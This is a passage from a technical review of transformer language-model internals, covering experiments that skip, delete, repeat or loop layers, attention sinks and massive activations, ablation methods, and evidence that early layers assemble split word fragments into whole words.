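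Skipping a layer in the first half of the network strongly changed what later layers did. Skipping one in the second half changed later layers much less but affected the model's predictions just as much. The layers in the second half therefore seem to contribute to the predictions largely independently of each other, which would explain why changing their order does little harm even though they aren't redundant.

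This seems to conflict with Lad and colleagues' finding that removing a single middle layer usually has little effect, but the two studies used different models and measures. Lad and colleagues averaged over a million tokens, which can hide damage at a few positions, whereas Csordás and colleagues recorded the worst case.

In another version of the experiment, Csordás and colleagues chose a position in the text, skipped a layer only up to that position, and measured the effect only on later tokens. This time, skipping a layer in the second half of the network had almost no effect, except for a few layers at the very top. They conclude that the first half produces information that later positions use, while the second half mainly refines the prediction at the current position.

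This version is more relevant to detokenization, because later tokens must be able to use a word once the model has assembled it. But it narrows the search only to the first 40 layers, which will also pass on much other information, such as the numbers in a maths problem and what they refer to.

In Qwen 3 32B, by contrast, the early layers made little use of each other's output at previous positions, and the model combined information from earlier tokens only around layer 40. This would count against early word assembly, which has to combine fragments from several positions, only if the earlier fragments had to go through several layers first. Skipping a layer leaves each fragment's embedding in the residual stream, and an early layer at the end of the word could read those embeddings directly.

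### Removing half the layers for good

Engineers have a practical reason to look for spare layers, since a model with fewer layers is cheaper to run. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed blocks of layers from seven models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters. To choose a block of n layers, they compared the stream before and after every possible block of that length, using the angular distance

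d = arccos(cosine similarity) / π

which is 0 for vectors in the same direction and 0.5 for vectors at right angles. They removed the block with the smallest distance, usually deep in the network, and then briefly retrained the model on ordinary web text to repair the join.

As layers were removed, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general and professional knowledge, stayed nearly level and then dropped suddenly to the level of random guessing. The drop came after removing 45–55% of the layers in Llama-2 models, 35% in Mistral-7B, 25% in Phi-2 and about 20% in Qwen models. Retraining improved these results only modestly.

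Retraining made a much bigger difference to next-token prediction than to MMLU scores. Prediction collapsed at about the same point as MMLU without retraining, but with retraining its error grew slowly and steadily as more layers were removed. In Llama-2-70B, this continued until at least 80% of the layers (64 of 80) were gone. Sun and colleagues had less success when they skipped layers in Llama-2-7b and then retrained it on one set of science questions. Retraining helped when they had skipped less than 30% of the layers and did harm when they had skipped more.

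Llama-2-70B kept most of its accuracy on MMLU after losing nearly half its layers, mostly deep ones. MMLU questions on subjects such as law and medicine contain many terms that a tokenizer splits, and a model that couldn't put them back together would presumably do badly. The remaining layers must therefore have been enough to read those terms.

Performance on maths word problems and HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, fell as soon as Gromov and colleagues removed any layers. They infer that deep layers matter more for reasoning than for knowledge. But Sun and colleagues had counted HellaSwag among the tasks that need little reasoning and on which performance holds up well when layers are changed, so the two groups disagree about which tasks depend on reasoning.

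Gromov and colleagues also gave the model MMLU questions and had it write out its reasoning before answering. Its accuracy again stayed level until they had removed many layers. This counts against the idea that long answers fail simply because small mistakes add up. It isn't a strong test, though, because the intact model scored only about 43% when it wrote out its reasoning, compared with about 69% when it answered directly. Guessing would score 25%.

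### Why so many layers can go

Gromov and colleagues explain the robustness by writing the final state of the stream as a sum:

h_L = h₀ + f₀(h₀) + f₁(h₁) + … + f_{L−1}(h_{L−1})

Here h₀ is the embedding and L is the number of layers. Each term depends on the ones before it, so removing a layer changes the input to every later layer, whereas losing a few of many independent terms would hardly matter. Gromov and colleagues therefore expect deleting a layer to do little damage only where the stream changes slowly from layer to layer, and early deletions to do more damage because more layers follow.

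This second point could explain some of the fragility of early layers without reference to tokens or words. But its effect should decline gradually with depth. In a 32-layer model, 31 layers come after layer 0 and 30 after layer 1, so the number of later layers can't explain why deleting layer 0 is catastrophic and deleting layer 1 usually isn't.

Csordás and colleagues trace the related idea of a network as a collection of shallower ones to Veit, Wilber and Belongie's *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016). A route can go through or around each layer, so a network of 32 layers has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, routes. Deleting any one layer, including the first, removes half of them. The routes are strictly separate only if the layers are linear, which they aren't.

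### Training a model to skip its middle

If middle layers are partly redundant, a model might learn to skip them where it doesn't need them. Lawson and Aitchison (2025), in *Learning to Skip the Middle Layers of Transformers*, tried this with 12-layer models. Each layer in the first half could add to a score for each token position. Once the score reached 1, that position skipped ahead to the matching layer in the second half. For example, a position that stopped at layer 3 missed layers 3 to 8 and rejoined at layer 9. Other positions could not read from it in the layers it skipped.

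Part of the motivation was Kaplan and colleagues' finding that early layers gather a word's information at its last token. If the information in the "n", "ort" and "he" of "northeastern" is already at "astern", the middle layers may not need to process the first three tokens.

For the same estimated amount of computation, Lawson and Aitchison's layer-skipping models predicted text no better than ordinary models with fewer layers. Without pressure to skip, the models learned to skip almost nothing.

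A layer that can be removed from a trained model with little harm may therefore still have been useful during training. But these were small, twelve-layer models trained on about 10 billion tokens, and they may have needed every layer. Gromov and colleagues found that larger and deeper models generally tolerated the removal of layers better.

### Running the middle twice

A block of layers can also run more than once. If layers i to j − 1 run twice, the output of the first pass goes back into layer i, and the output of the second pass goes to layer j. No layer is skipped, but on the second pass layer i receives an input that the block has already processed.

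David Noel Ng (2026), in *LLM Neuroanatomy II*, tested the effect of repeating every possible block of layers in Qwen3.5-27B, a 64-layer model, without retraining it. Repeating blocks in the middle improved the model's scores, while repeating layers near either end lowered them. Ng published the work on a personal blog in March 2026, with the code. It followed a 2024 experiment in which repeating seven middle layers took a version of Qwen2-72B to the top of a public leaderboard.

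The search used only 16 maths questions and 16 questions about emotions in social situations. In this search, the best single block was layers 24 to 34, which raised the maths score by 0.12. That is the value of about two questions. Ng then retested 397 of the most promising arrangements, including blocks in combination, on 120 maths questions and 139 social scenarios. Four simple blocks gave the best results for their size:

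| Layers repeated | Extra layers to run | Gain in maths | Gain on social scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 1.6% | 0.018 | 0.095 |
| 31–33 | 4.7% | 0.021 | 0.097 |
| 30–34 | 7.8% | 0.028 | 0.098 |
| 26–33 | 12.5% | 0.028 | 0.101 |

The largest gain in maths is now only about three questions in 120. The final scores are probably somewhat too high, because Ng used the same questions to choose the winners and to score them. The gains on social scenarios are larger and similar for all four blocks.

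Ng believes the middle layers form circuits that must run as a unit, with an important one around layers 30 to 34. The table gives little support for this, since repeating layer 33 alone produced about 94% of the largest gain on social scenarios.

Ng also compared the model's internal states for four texts: a factual sentence and a line of poetry, each in English and Chinese. Up to about layer 5, the states were more alike for texts in the same language, but from about layer 10 to layer 50, they were more alike for texts with the same content. Ng interprets this as an early stage that converts different languages into a common format, followed by a long stage of reasoning in that format. The layers that tolerate repetition are roughly those in the second stage.

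Four texts are too few to establish these boundaries. The result is also clearest after subtracting the average of the four states at each layer, and this subtraction itself produces some of the contrast. If the four resulting vectors have equal length, the six cosine similarities between them must average −1/3, so when the pairs with the same content become more alike, the other pairs have to become less alike.

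Ng found that running layer 33 one extra time helped, while Sun and colleagues found that copies of the centre layer were disastrous. The results differ because Ng kept all the other layers, whereas Sun and colleagues overwrote whole blocks with the copies. Layers can also be repeated without adding more to the stream than usual. *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (2026) describes a version of Qwen3 that does this with four middle layers, 15 to 18, without retraining. If F(u) is everything the four layers add to a stream u, each of K passes adds F(u)/K. The total is about the same as in a single normal pass, but each pass after the first works on a stream that already includes the earlier changes.

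### Models built to loop

Several developers now build looped middle layers into their models from the start. *Hyperloop Transformers* (2026) uses this design and cites two studies from 2025 that found it particularly effective. The *LLM Architecture Gallery*, Sebastian Raschka's online reference on model designs, includes three examples from October and November 2026: Nvidia's Dory1.0 4B, Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling 2 Mini, and Z.ai's GLM-5.4.

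| Model | First layers, run once | Looped layers | Last layers, run once | Layer runs per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dory1.0 4B | 0–7 | 8–27, twice | 28–35 | 56 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 0–5 | 6–17, three times | 18–23 | 48 |
| GLM-5.4 | 0–25 | 26–53, twice | 54–77 | 106 |

Looping the middle layers is meant to get more computation out of the same number of parameters. Thinking Machines Lab says looping lets its model reach the right answer with fewer tokens (announcement quoted in Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.4*). Dory and Inkling also feed the output of their first layers into every pass through the loop, so the middle layers always have direct access to it.

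GLM-5.4 is the closest of the three to the experiments on finished models. Z.ai built it by looping 28 layers of its existing GLM-5 base model and continuing to train it, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Zhipu Ships GLM-5.4, a Loop Transformer Coding Model With Vision*. Z.ai's announcement gave no benchmark scores for the model, as Maier (2026) notes in *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice*, so it is unclear how much the loop helps. *Unlocking the Power of Loops in Pretrained LLMs with Loop Residuals* describes another method from November 2026 that also divides an existing model into a beginning, a looped middle and an end, and then retrains it.

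These designs follow the same division that Sun and colleagues and Ng found in ordinary models, but other models loop every layer instead of only the middle ones. Nanbeige 4.2, a small model from July 2026, runs all 22 of its layers twice, and Ouro, from 2025, runs all 48 of its layers four times, according to Raschka's page on *looped depth sharing*. In Nanbeige, layer 0 receives raw embeddings on the first pass and the output of the last layer on the second, so a first layer can evidently learn to handle both. An ordinary model may fail when its first layers run twice simply because those layers never received such input in training, whatever their function.

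## Other reasons why the first layers may be fragile

Deleting a model's first layer removes everything that layer did, so the damage may come from losing something other than the joining of word fragments. The first layers may also create a fixed reference point that attention in later layers relies on, or bring the residual stream up to its usual size. Some of the damage may come from replacing the layer's output with zeros, which later layers were not trained to handle. Any of these could make the first layers fragile even in a model that never had to join word fragments.

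### Attention sinks

The weights that an attention head assigns must add up to one, so a head can't give every position a weight of zero. Many heads get a similar effect by giving most of their weight to one position, usually the first, which contributes almost nothing to the head's output. Researchers call such a position an attention sink.

If the sink disappeared, every head that uses it would behave differently. For example, suppose a head gives 90% of its attention weight to the first position and 10% to all the others. Without the sink, the other weights would grow tenfold, because a head's weights must add up to one, and the head would add about ten times as much to the residual stream. In a model where most heads have a sink, this could happen in nearly every layer.

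Sinks usually appear together with massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates of the stream at the same position. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested whether one causes the other in Llama 3 8B. They removed the layer 0 MLP's output only at the first position, which holds a special token marking the beginning of the text, and the sinks vanished at every depth.

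| In Llama 3 8B | Intact model | Without the first MLP's output at the first position |
|---|---|---|
| Heads with a sink at the first position | 85–100% | 0% |
| Length of the first position's vector | at least 100 times the others' | at most twice the others' |
| Entropy of the stream | 0.02 bits | 0.4–0.5 bits |

A head counts as having a sink if it gives the first position at least 30% of its attention on average. The entropy here measures how evenly the vectors at all positions spread over different directions.

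Deleting all of layer 0 also makes this change, so it should remove the sinks in Llama 3 8B too. But none of the three measures shows how much worse the model's answers become without the sinks.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, come closer to measuring that. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to follow instructions, then blanked out the first token's input to attention, starting at the layer where its massive activation emerges, and left all other positions unchanged. Scores on three multiple-choice tests fell almost to chance.

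| First token's input to attention | MMLU | PIQA | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 53.8% | 80.3% | 86.7% |
| Blanked after fine-tuning | 27.7% | 49.4% | 29.7% |
| Blanked during fine-tuning as well | 52.4% | 77.2% | 85.1% |
| Guessing | 25% | 50% | about 25% |

Damage at a single position can therefore ruin a trained model's performance, even though that position contains no information about how to join the fragments of later words. The third row shows that the model, given a chance to adapt, can do almost as well without that position.

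Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, when they trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch. Adding a normalisation step after each attention part and MLP cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520. The share of sinks hardly changed (46.0% to 44.7%), and perplexity improved slightly, from 10.1 to 9.8. Some versions with gates on the attention output had almost no sinks or massive activations and predicted text about as well. Models can therefore learn to work without either feature, but a model trained with them may fail if they are suddenly removed.

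If the loss of attention sinks explains the fragility, deleting the layer that produces the massive activations should be catastrophic. Which layer this is varies a good deal between models.

| Model | Number of layers | Massive activations arise at |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | layer 0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | layer 1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | layer 3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | layers 3 and 4 |
| Pythia 410M | 24 | mainly layer 5 |
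| Qwen3 8B | 36 | layer 6 |

The figures for Llama 3 and Pythia come from Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, and the others come from Sun, Canziani and colleagues. Shi and colleagues list layer 7 for Qwen3 8B, which agrees with the table if they count layers from one. But they place the origin of massive activations in Llama 3.1 8B at their layer 6, while the table gives layer 0 for the closely related Llama 3 8B. Either the two releases differ or the result depends on how one decides that an activation has become massive.

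Pythia 410M is a problem for the sink explanation. To get rid of its massive activations, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues had to remove MLP outputs at layers 0, 5, 6 and 7, and removing only one stage had a partial effect. But when Lad and colleagues deleted single layers from the same model, the collapse came at layer 0, and deleting a deeper layer generally did little harm.

The explanation could survive if deleting layer 0 prevented massive activations from forming later. Sun, Canziani and colleagues worked out how the MLP of layer 1 produces them in Llama 2 7B. For each affected coordinate, the output is approximately

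λ · (s · x)²

where x is the MLP's normalised input, s is a fixed direction and λ is a large constant. The more closely x points along s, the larger the output, and the square makes the effect steep. If deleting layer 0 halved s · x, the output would fall to a quarter.

The stream at the first position reliably points in this direction because the first token can attend only to itself. Attention therefore applies the same linear transformation to whichever token comes first, and this pushes the stream towards s. In Llama 2 7B, 31,887 of the 32,000 vocabulary items produced massive activations when placed first, so the effect depends almost entirely on the token's position.

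Attention sinks are therefore a serious alternative explanation where the fragile layer also produces the massive activations, as it may in the Llama models. They explain less of the fragility in Pythia. They can't explain it in ResNets, the image networks whose first layer was also exceptionally important, because ResNets have no attention.

### Mixing before the sinks appear

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues propose their own three phases, called mix, compress and refine. In roughly the first 20% of the layers, attention spreads widely, so each position gathers information from many others. Then massive activations appear, most heads attend to the sink, and little information moves between positions until about 85% of the way through the model. In the last layers, the vectors at different positions become similar in length again, and heads attend to specific positions, such as the previous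 token.

In this account, the first phase could include detokenization, but the early layers have the broader role of building up context of all kinds. That phase also ends with a visible event, the appearance of massive activations, whereas Lad and colleagues describe fuzzy boundaries.

The evidence for mixing is a score based on the entropy of each head's attention weights, a score that is high when the head spreads its attention evenly and low when it concentrates on a few positions. Early layers scored above 0.7, and the score fell to 0.3–0.4 once massive activations appeared. In Pythia 410M, the early scores barely differed between prompts with strong and weak sinks.

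This score is a poor guide to word assembly. A head that attended only from a word's last token to its first fragment would score zero, although it would be doing what detokenization requires. The subjoiner head that Lad and colleagues found attends most strongly to one fragment, so it would tend to score low on split words. A few such heads could assemble words in an early layer with a high average score, or continue to do so in a later layer where most heads had an attention sink.

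The word "compress" also needs care. If M is the squared length of the first position's vector and R is the sum of the squared lengths of all the others, then at least a fraction

M / (M + R)

of the total lies along a single direction. With 99 ordinary vectors of length 1 and a first vector of length 100, that is 10,000 / 10,099, or 99%. The entropy must then be low, however varied the other 99 vectors are.

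Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove this bound and show that it is nearly exact in the middle layers of Pythia 410M and Llama 3 8B. The low entropy therefore comes mostly from one position. It doesn't show that the model has compressed its information about the words in the text or discarded the identity of their tokens.

### Size and error growth

*Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (Basu, Basu and Deb, 2026) reports that the first layer of GPT-2 Small multiplies the norm of the residual stream by about 11. This alone could make deleting the layer harmful. Later layers normalise their input, so they would probably still write outputs of roughly their usual size, but onto a stream with a much smaller norm.

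Suppose the embedding has length 1, layer 0 normally brings the stream to length 11, and layer 1 then adds a vector of length 3. In the intact model, that vector is about a quarter as long as the stream. Without layer 0, a vector of that length is three times as long as the embedding, which becomes a minor part of the total. Multiplying the stream by 11 after deleting layer 0 would restore its length but none of the lost information. If this recovered most of the model's original predictions, scale would be the main problem.

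Basu and colleagues were interested in how errors grow on their way through the network. They added a small disturbance to the embeddings and measured the relative error at each depth, defined as

V = |error|² / |stream|²

The ratio of V after a layer to V before it, called ρ, is below 1 if the layer shrinks the relative error and above 1 if it amplifies it. In GPT-2 Small, layer 0 had a ρ of about 0.25. The layer made the error about 5.5 times longer and the stream 11 times longer, so the error relative to the stream fell by half and its square fell to a quarter.

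They then removed single layers from Llama 2 7B, which has a perplexity of 5.47 when intact. For 21 of the 31 layers they tested, removal raised perplexity by less than 0.5. Removing layer 12 raised it the least, by 0.22, while removing layer 0 or layer 1 caused a catastrophic increase.

Basu and colleagues argue that a layer whose ρ is close to 1 is usually safe to remove. Layer 12, with a ρ of 1.043, and layer 0, with 9.41, fit this claim. But layer 1 had a ρ of only 1.13, which is hardly high enough to predict that removing it would be catastrophic. Across the layers of Llama 2 7B, the rank correlation between the damage from removing a layer and the distance of its ρ from 1 was 0.46. In Mistral-7B it was 0.12, which is not significantly different from zero.

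Comparing the first layers of the two models gives even less support to error growth as the explanation. Layer 0 shrinks relative errors in GPT-2 Small and amplifies them ninefold in Llama 2 7B, yet both models depend on it heavily. Deleting layer 0 also introduces an error after that layer, so only the later layers can shrink or amplify it. In GPT-2 Small, all the later layers shrink relative errors too, so an error of a given relative size should do less harm if it enters early. The harm must come from the size of the initial error or from the information it destroys.

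Another result from Basu and colleagues helps with that question, though they compressed weights rather than deleting a layer. They replaced one of GPT-2 Small's 468 matrices, the first in layer 0's MLP, with a crude approximation, and perplexity rose from 23.0 to 459,927.

Perplexity is e raised to the average of −ln P, where P is the probability the model gives to the token that comes next. A GPT-2 model that gave all 50,257 tokens the same probability would have a perplexity of 50,257. The compressed model's perplexity was about nine times higher, which means it often gave high probabilities to wrong tokens. When Lad and colleagues deleted layer 0, the predictions instead became spread out and uncertain. A badly approximated MLP seems to give the later layers misleading information, while deleting the whole layer leaves them with too little information.

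In the same layer, Basu and colleagues could compress the value matrices with almost no harm to the model, even at extreme settings. These matrices determine what information attention carries between positions. If layer 0 were indispensable because it gathers information from neighbouring tokens, compressing them should also have done serious harm. The result suggests that GPT-2 Small depends mostly on how layer 0 transforms each position individually, which supports the idea that the layer acts as an extension of the embedding.

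This evidence is limited because an average over ordinary prose could again hide serious damage at the few split words. The extreme numbers are also largely due to the crude method. With a pruning method that accounts for typical inputs, removing half the weights of the most sensitive type of matrix in GPT-2 Small raised perplexity by only about 1 point.

Which layers were fragile also depended on the model. In GPT-2 Small, crudely compressing the same MLP matrix was disastrous in layers 0, 1 and 2 but nearly harmless from layer 3 on. In GPT-2 Medium, which has twice as many layers, only layer 0 was so sensitive. Compressing its matrix gave a perplexity of 315,029, compared with 20.9 for layer 1. Wider models generally tolerated more pruning of layer 0, although Qwen3-8B tolerated less than Mistral-7B, whose residual stream has the same width. Redundancy would explain this pattern, since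 a wider model has more weights that can do similar work, but word assembly does not obviously explain it.

### What should replace the missing output

Zero ablation is meant to measure the effect of removing the information in a component's output, which assumes that zero is a neutral value. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, point out that setting the output to zero can also insert false information, either by making the input look like a different one or by putting the model in a state it has never been in.

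They illustrate the difference with a model that relies on one component to tell two inputs apart. Without the component's information, the sensible prediction is 50% for each answer, and the KL divergence from the original prediction is ln 2, or about 0.69. If the replacement value instead signals the wrong input, the model gives the right answer a probability of zero and the divergence is infinite, even though the component carries the same information in both cases.

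Mean ablation often does less damage, but the average can also be a value that later layers never receive in normal use. For example, if a component always writes either +1 or −1, its average is zero. Li and Janson therefore use optimal ablation, which replaces the component's output with the constant that does the least damage. This constant is the same for every input, so it carries no information about the text. If another uninformative replacement does more damage, the extra damage must come from the replacement itself rather than from the lost information.

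They compared the methods on GPT-2 Small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should continue with "John". They ablated each of the 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs separately and measured the KL divergence from the original prediction.

| Replacement for a component's output | Average damage |
|---|---|
| Zero | 0.058 |
| Its output on another sentence | 0.056 |
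| Its average output | 0.041 |
| The best constant | 0.0035 |

On this task, about 94% of the average damage from zeroing came from using zero as the replacement value rather than from the lost information. Mean ablation removed less than a third of the damage, so it isn't a reliable correction.

The averages cover all 156 components, and the test didn't involve removing whole layers, so they don't show whether layer 0 would still be fragile with a better replacement. The rival explanations predict different results. If deletion does damage mainly by making the stream too short or removing the sinks, a well-chosen constant at each position could repair much of that damage. If layer 0 completes the embedding of each token, no constant can replace it, because the right output depends on the token.

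Li and Janson also leave the first position untouched when they use zero ablation. In their setup it always holds the same padding token, so its state carries no information about the text, and they regard it as part of the model's structure. If a whole layer were ablated this way, the result would largely exclude the damage from losing attention sinks. Lad and colleagues, by contrast, delete the layer at every position, including the first.

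A more specific replacement could test whether layer 0 matters because it acts as an extended embedding or because it assembles words. One could run the model on a large body of text and average layer 0's output for each vocabulary item, such as "astern", across all its contexts. Replacing the layer's actual output with that average would preserve most of what the layer does with the token alone and remove the effect of the particular neighbouring tokens. If predictions stayed good except at the ends of split words, layer 0 would be doing some of the assembly. If they stayed good there too, the layer would matter because of what it does with individual tokens.

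### Models that have no word fragments

Protein models offer another comparison. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and these models typically use one token for each, so they have no words to reassemble from several tokens. In *From Words to Amino Acids*, Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) studied 26 such models from seven families. Some predict the next amino acid, as a language model predicts the next token, while others predict hidden amino acids from those on both sides.

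The researchers adapted a test from Csordás and colleagues. They skipped a layer at some positions and recorded the largest effect on later layers at other positions. Skipping an early layer usually changed the layers after it a good deal, while skipping a late layer often changed them very little. This contrast was stronger in the larger models of ESM2, a widely used family of models that fill in hidden amino acids.

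Early layers can therefore matter more than late ones even in models that don't use subwords. But all five families that don't predict strictly from left to right also had a stretch of early layers that could be skipped with little effect on other positions. In ESM3, which also takes in data on a protein's structure and function, skipping layers in the first half tended to have small effects. Siji and colleagues suggest that some early layers may refine features at each position before those features matter at other positions.

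These results don't show whether layer 0 is as indispensable in protein models as in text models. The experiment measured effects on other positions, so a layer could score low and still be vital to the prediction at the same position. Something like detokenization, in Lad and colleagues' broad sense, is also possible even though each token is a single amino acid. Short patterns of amino acids can have a function of their own, and a model might combine the amino acids of such a pattern in its early layers.

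Models for tables of data are even further from language, since they treat the rows as a set with no order. *Is One Layer Enough?* compares six of them and finds that their stages are less pronounced than those of language models, and that they are more sensitive to swapping layers. A model can therefore depend heavily on the order of its layers without processing word fragments.

One of the six, TabICL, uses a separate network to compress each row into a single vector, and its main layers make predictions from those vectors. If first layers are fragile because they prepare the input, TabICL's first main layer should have less preparation to do, because the separate network has already done some of it. A language model's embedding table does much less preparation, since it gives each token the same vector in every context.

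The comparison favours a general input-encoding stage as the explanation for why early layers matter in so many kinds of network. In a language model, that stage could still include word assembly. Byte-level language models would be a sharper test, because they receive nearly every word in pieces. If assembly were the main reason for early fragility, these models should have more fragile layers than models with ordinary tokens, or their performance should drop further when one is deleted.

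### Layer 1 of Llama 2 7B

In Llama 2 7B, the competing explanations could both apply to layer 1. Basu and colleagues found that removing this layer was catastrophic, and Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced the model's massive activations to that layer's MLP. Busigin and Pinter place word assembly in this model mainly in the early layers. If layer 1 is the main site of word assembly, deleting it removes both that process and the source of the massive activations.

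Perplexity after deleting layer 1 combines the effects of losing the massive activation and losing any word assembly the layer does, so it can't be used to tell which loss did the damage. The massive activation normally stays in the residual stream until the MLP of layer 30 cancels it, so losing it could change attention in all 29 layers from 2 to 30. Removing layer 1 could therefore be catastrophic even if the layer did no word assembly. If it did all the word assembly, losing that might still add little to perplexity, which is averaged over ordinary text.

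According to Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, information moves most freely between positions before the massive activation exists. That would be a good time to gather word fragments, which might explain why the two functions share a layer. In Llama 2 7B, only the attention of layers 0 and 1 runs before the massive activation appears. In Qwen3 8B, massive activations arise at layer 6, after the attention of seven layers has run, so word assembly could be spread over more layers. Comparing the depth of assembly in the two models would test this idea.

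Deleting only the attention or only the MLP of layer 1 wouldn't cleanly separate word assembly from the massive activation. The MLP produces the massive activation, but early attention helps turn the first position's hidden state toward the direction that triggers it. Word assembly needs attention to bring the fragments together, and the MLP may then recognise the word.

Position is a better way to tell them apart, because the massive activation arises mainly at the first token and word assembly at the last token of each split word. An experimenter could delete layer 1 at some positions and leave it running at the others:

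| Where layer 1 is deleted | What the model loses |
|---|---|
| Only at the first position | the massive activation there, and probably the sinks that depend on it |
| Everywhere except the first position | the layer's other work, including any word assembly |
| Only at the last tokens of split words | that work at those words, with the sinks left in place |

Full stops and line breaks can also carry massive activations, so the second test would have to spare them too. The control for the third test would again be comparable words that the tokenizer doesn't split.

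## Signs of word assembly in activations and weights

The experiments described so far give only indirect evidence of what the early layers do, based on the damage caused by deleting or swapping layers. Researchers have also looked for assembled words directly, in the activations of unmodified models and in their weights.

### Neurons that respond to phrases

The idea of detokenization came from studies of single neurons. In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) trace the term to Nelson Elhage and colleagues, who used it in 2022 to describe what the first layers of their models seemed to do. Elhage's group had found neurons that responded to "Libertarian", a word their tokenizer split into "Libert" and "arian".

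A year later, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues searched Pythia models for neurons of this kind (*Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, 2023). They chose 21 compounds that mean something different from their parts, such as "social security" and "prime factors", and trained probes that could read only a few MLP neurons at a time. A neuron had to be active on "social security" but not on "social" followed by another word or "security" preceded by another word. For each compound, many single neurons passed this test almost perfectly.

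On a wider sample of text, the same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. One neuron in layer 1 of the smallest Pythia model was active on both "prime factors" and "International Coven". Of the 20 texts that activated it most, 16 contained German words beginning with "Schönhe", so looking only at those texts would have been misleading.

Identifying a phrase therefore takes a small group of neurons. For "social security", the summed activity of three neurons in one layer separated the phrase almost perfectly from everything else. Suppose each of the three has an activity of 1 on "social security" and up to 1.5 on a hundred other phrases, but no other phrase activates more than one of them. The sum is then 3 for "social security" and at most 1.5 for anything else. This arrangement suits phrases because they rarely occur at the same position. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows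 2.5 billion pairs, but only one pair can end at any given position.

Gurnee and colleagues predicted that such neurons would have large input weights and strongly negative biases (a bias is a constant added to the neuron's input). If "social" and "security" each add 1 to the input and the bias is −1.5, the neuron is active only when both are present. Neurons with both properties were most common in roughly the first quarter of the layers, which fits early detection of phrases. But the test compounds consisted mostly of whole words, so this supports detokenization only in the broad sense.

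Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2024) later found more specialised neurons in OPT, a family of models from Meta. *Neurons in Large Language Models* describes neurons in the first half of the network that are active on one to five particular tokens and almost no others. The largest model, with 66 billion parameters, had 5,351 of them. Together they responded to more than 10,000 tokens, but those in any single layer responded to at most about 1,500, and most of the tokens in each layer were ones that no earlier layer had covered. Results for sequences of two and three tokens were similar.

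This division of labour fits the earlier suggestion that several layers share the work of assembling words, which would explain why deleting one of layers 1 to 3 usually does little harm. Over 80% of the token detectors also produced output that opposed the token that had activated them, which may help remove information about that token's identity.

### Reading the word at its last fragment

A neuron that responds to "Libertarian" shows that the model detects the sequence, but not that it has built a representation of the word. Kaplan and colleagues therefore tried to read whole words from the residual stream at each word's last fragment. They worked mainly with Llama-2-7b and found similar trends in three other models.

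The first experiment tested whether the residual stream distinguishes words from nonwords. It used 10,000 English words that the tokenizer splits, and nonwords made by shuffling the fragments among those words, keeping first fragments first and last fragments last. A classifier then classified each sequence as a word or nonword based on the four most similar examples in its training data. Its accuracy was near chance in the first layers, rose between layers 2 and 6, and peaked at 89% at layer 13.

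Such a classifier might only be detecting fragments that often occur together. Kaplan and colleagues checked this by running it on the second-to-last fragment of longer words, where the fragments so far also often occur together but the word is incomplete. Its accuracy was only 61%. Its errors were plausible, such as classifying "nonwith" as a word and "Unitarianism" as gibberish.

To find out which word the stream represents, they took words that have their own token, such as "cats", and split them artificially, for example into "ca" and "ts". They then compared the state at the last fragment with every vector in the input embedding table, and counted the reading as successful if the closest vector was that of "cats". This method is a variant of the logit lens, used to identify the current word instead of the next token. In a second version, they split the words by introducing a typo.

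Words that the tokenizer always splits have no vector in the embedding table. Kaplan and colleagues studied these words with a method called Patchscopes. They took the hidden state from a word's last fragment, put it into a new prompt in place of a word the model was told to repeat, and checked whether the model wrote out the original word.

| Input to Llama-2-7b | Method | Best layers | Success there | Success at any layer |
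|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-token words, split artificially | closest embedding | about 15 | over 80% | 93.2% |
| Single-token words with a typo | closest embedding | about 15 | about 40% | 66% |
| Words the tokenizer always splits | repetition | 5–7 | 64% | 77.4% |

The two methods differ by about ten layers on where words are easiest to read. The depth at which a word becomes readable depends on the method as well as the model, so this gap needn't mean that the model assembles naturally split words sooner. The embedding method requires the state to resemble one particular input vector, whereas the repetition method sends the state through the whole network again, so the layers of the second run can finish assembling a word that was only partly assembled in the first.

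The repetition test has another weakness. The correct answer is the word's original series of fragments, so a state that stored "un", "h" and "appiness" as a list could pass without representing "unhappiness" as a unit. Artificial splits are better evidence that the model represents a word as a unit, because it has to produce something close to the vector for "cats" from fragments that normally have quite different vectors.

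### Attention first, then the MLP

Kaplan and colleagues propose that attention first moves information from the word's earlier fragments to its last one, and that MLPs then use this information to retrieve the whole word from a kind of internal dictionary.

For the first step, they measured how much the second fragment attends to the first in 5,571 two-token words, and compared this with how much single-token words attend to the token before them. The split words attended significantly more to the preceding token in layers 1 and 2, and less from layer 3 to layer 17. They also attended slightly less in layer 0, so this measure gives no sign that assembly begins there in Llama-2-7b.

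Attention to neighbours may fall after layer 2 because the last fragment already contains the relevant information from the first. This is a more natural explanation than attention sinks taking over. Sinks should affect both groups of words, so they don't readily explain why split words start above the comparison group and end up below it.

For the second step, the researchers applied the embedding method to each MLP's output, using the words with typos. The intended word appeared in at least one MLP output for about 70% of these words, a few layers before it appeared in the residual stream.

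For words such as "eating", split into "eat" and "ing", zeroing the MLP outputs that matched the whole word cut successful readings from 85% to 18%. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen MLP outputs made almost no difference. This result follows partly from the method, because the stream is a sum, and removing the terms that most resemble a word will make the sum resemble it less.

Kaplan and colleagues split the names of countries and asked the model for their capitals. This test avoids the problem because it measures the model's answers.

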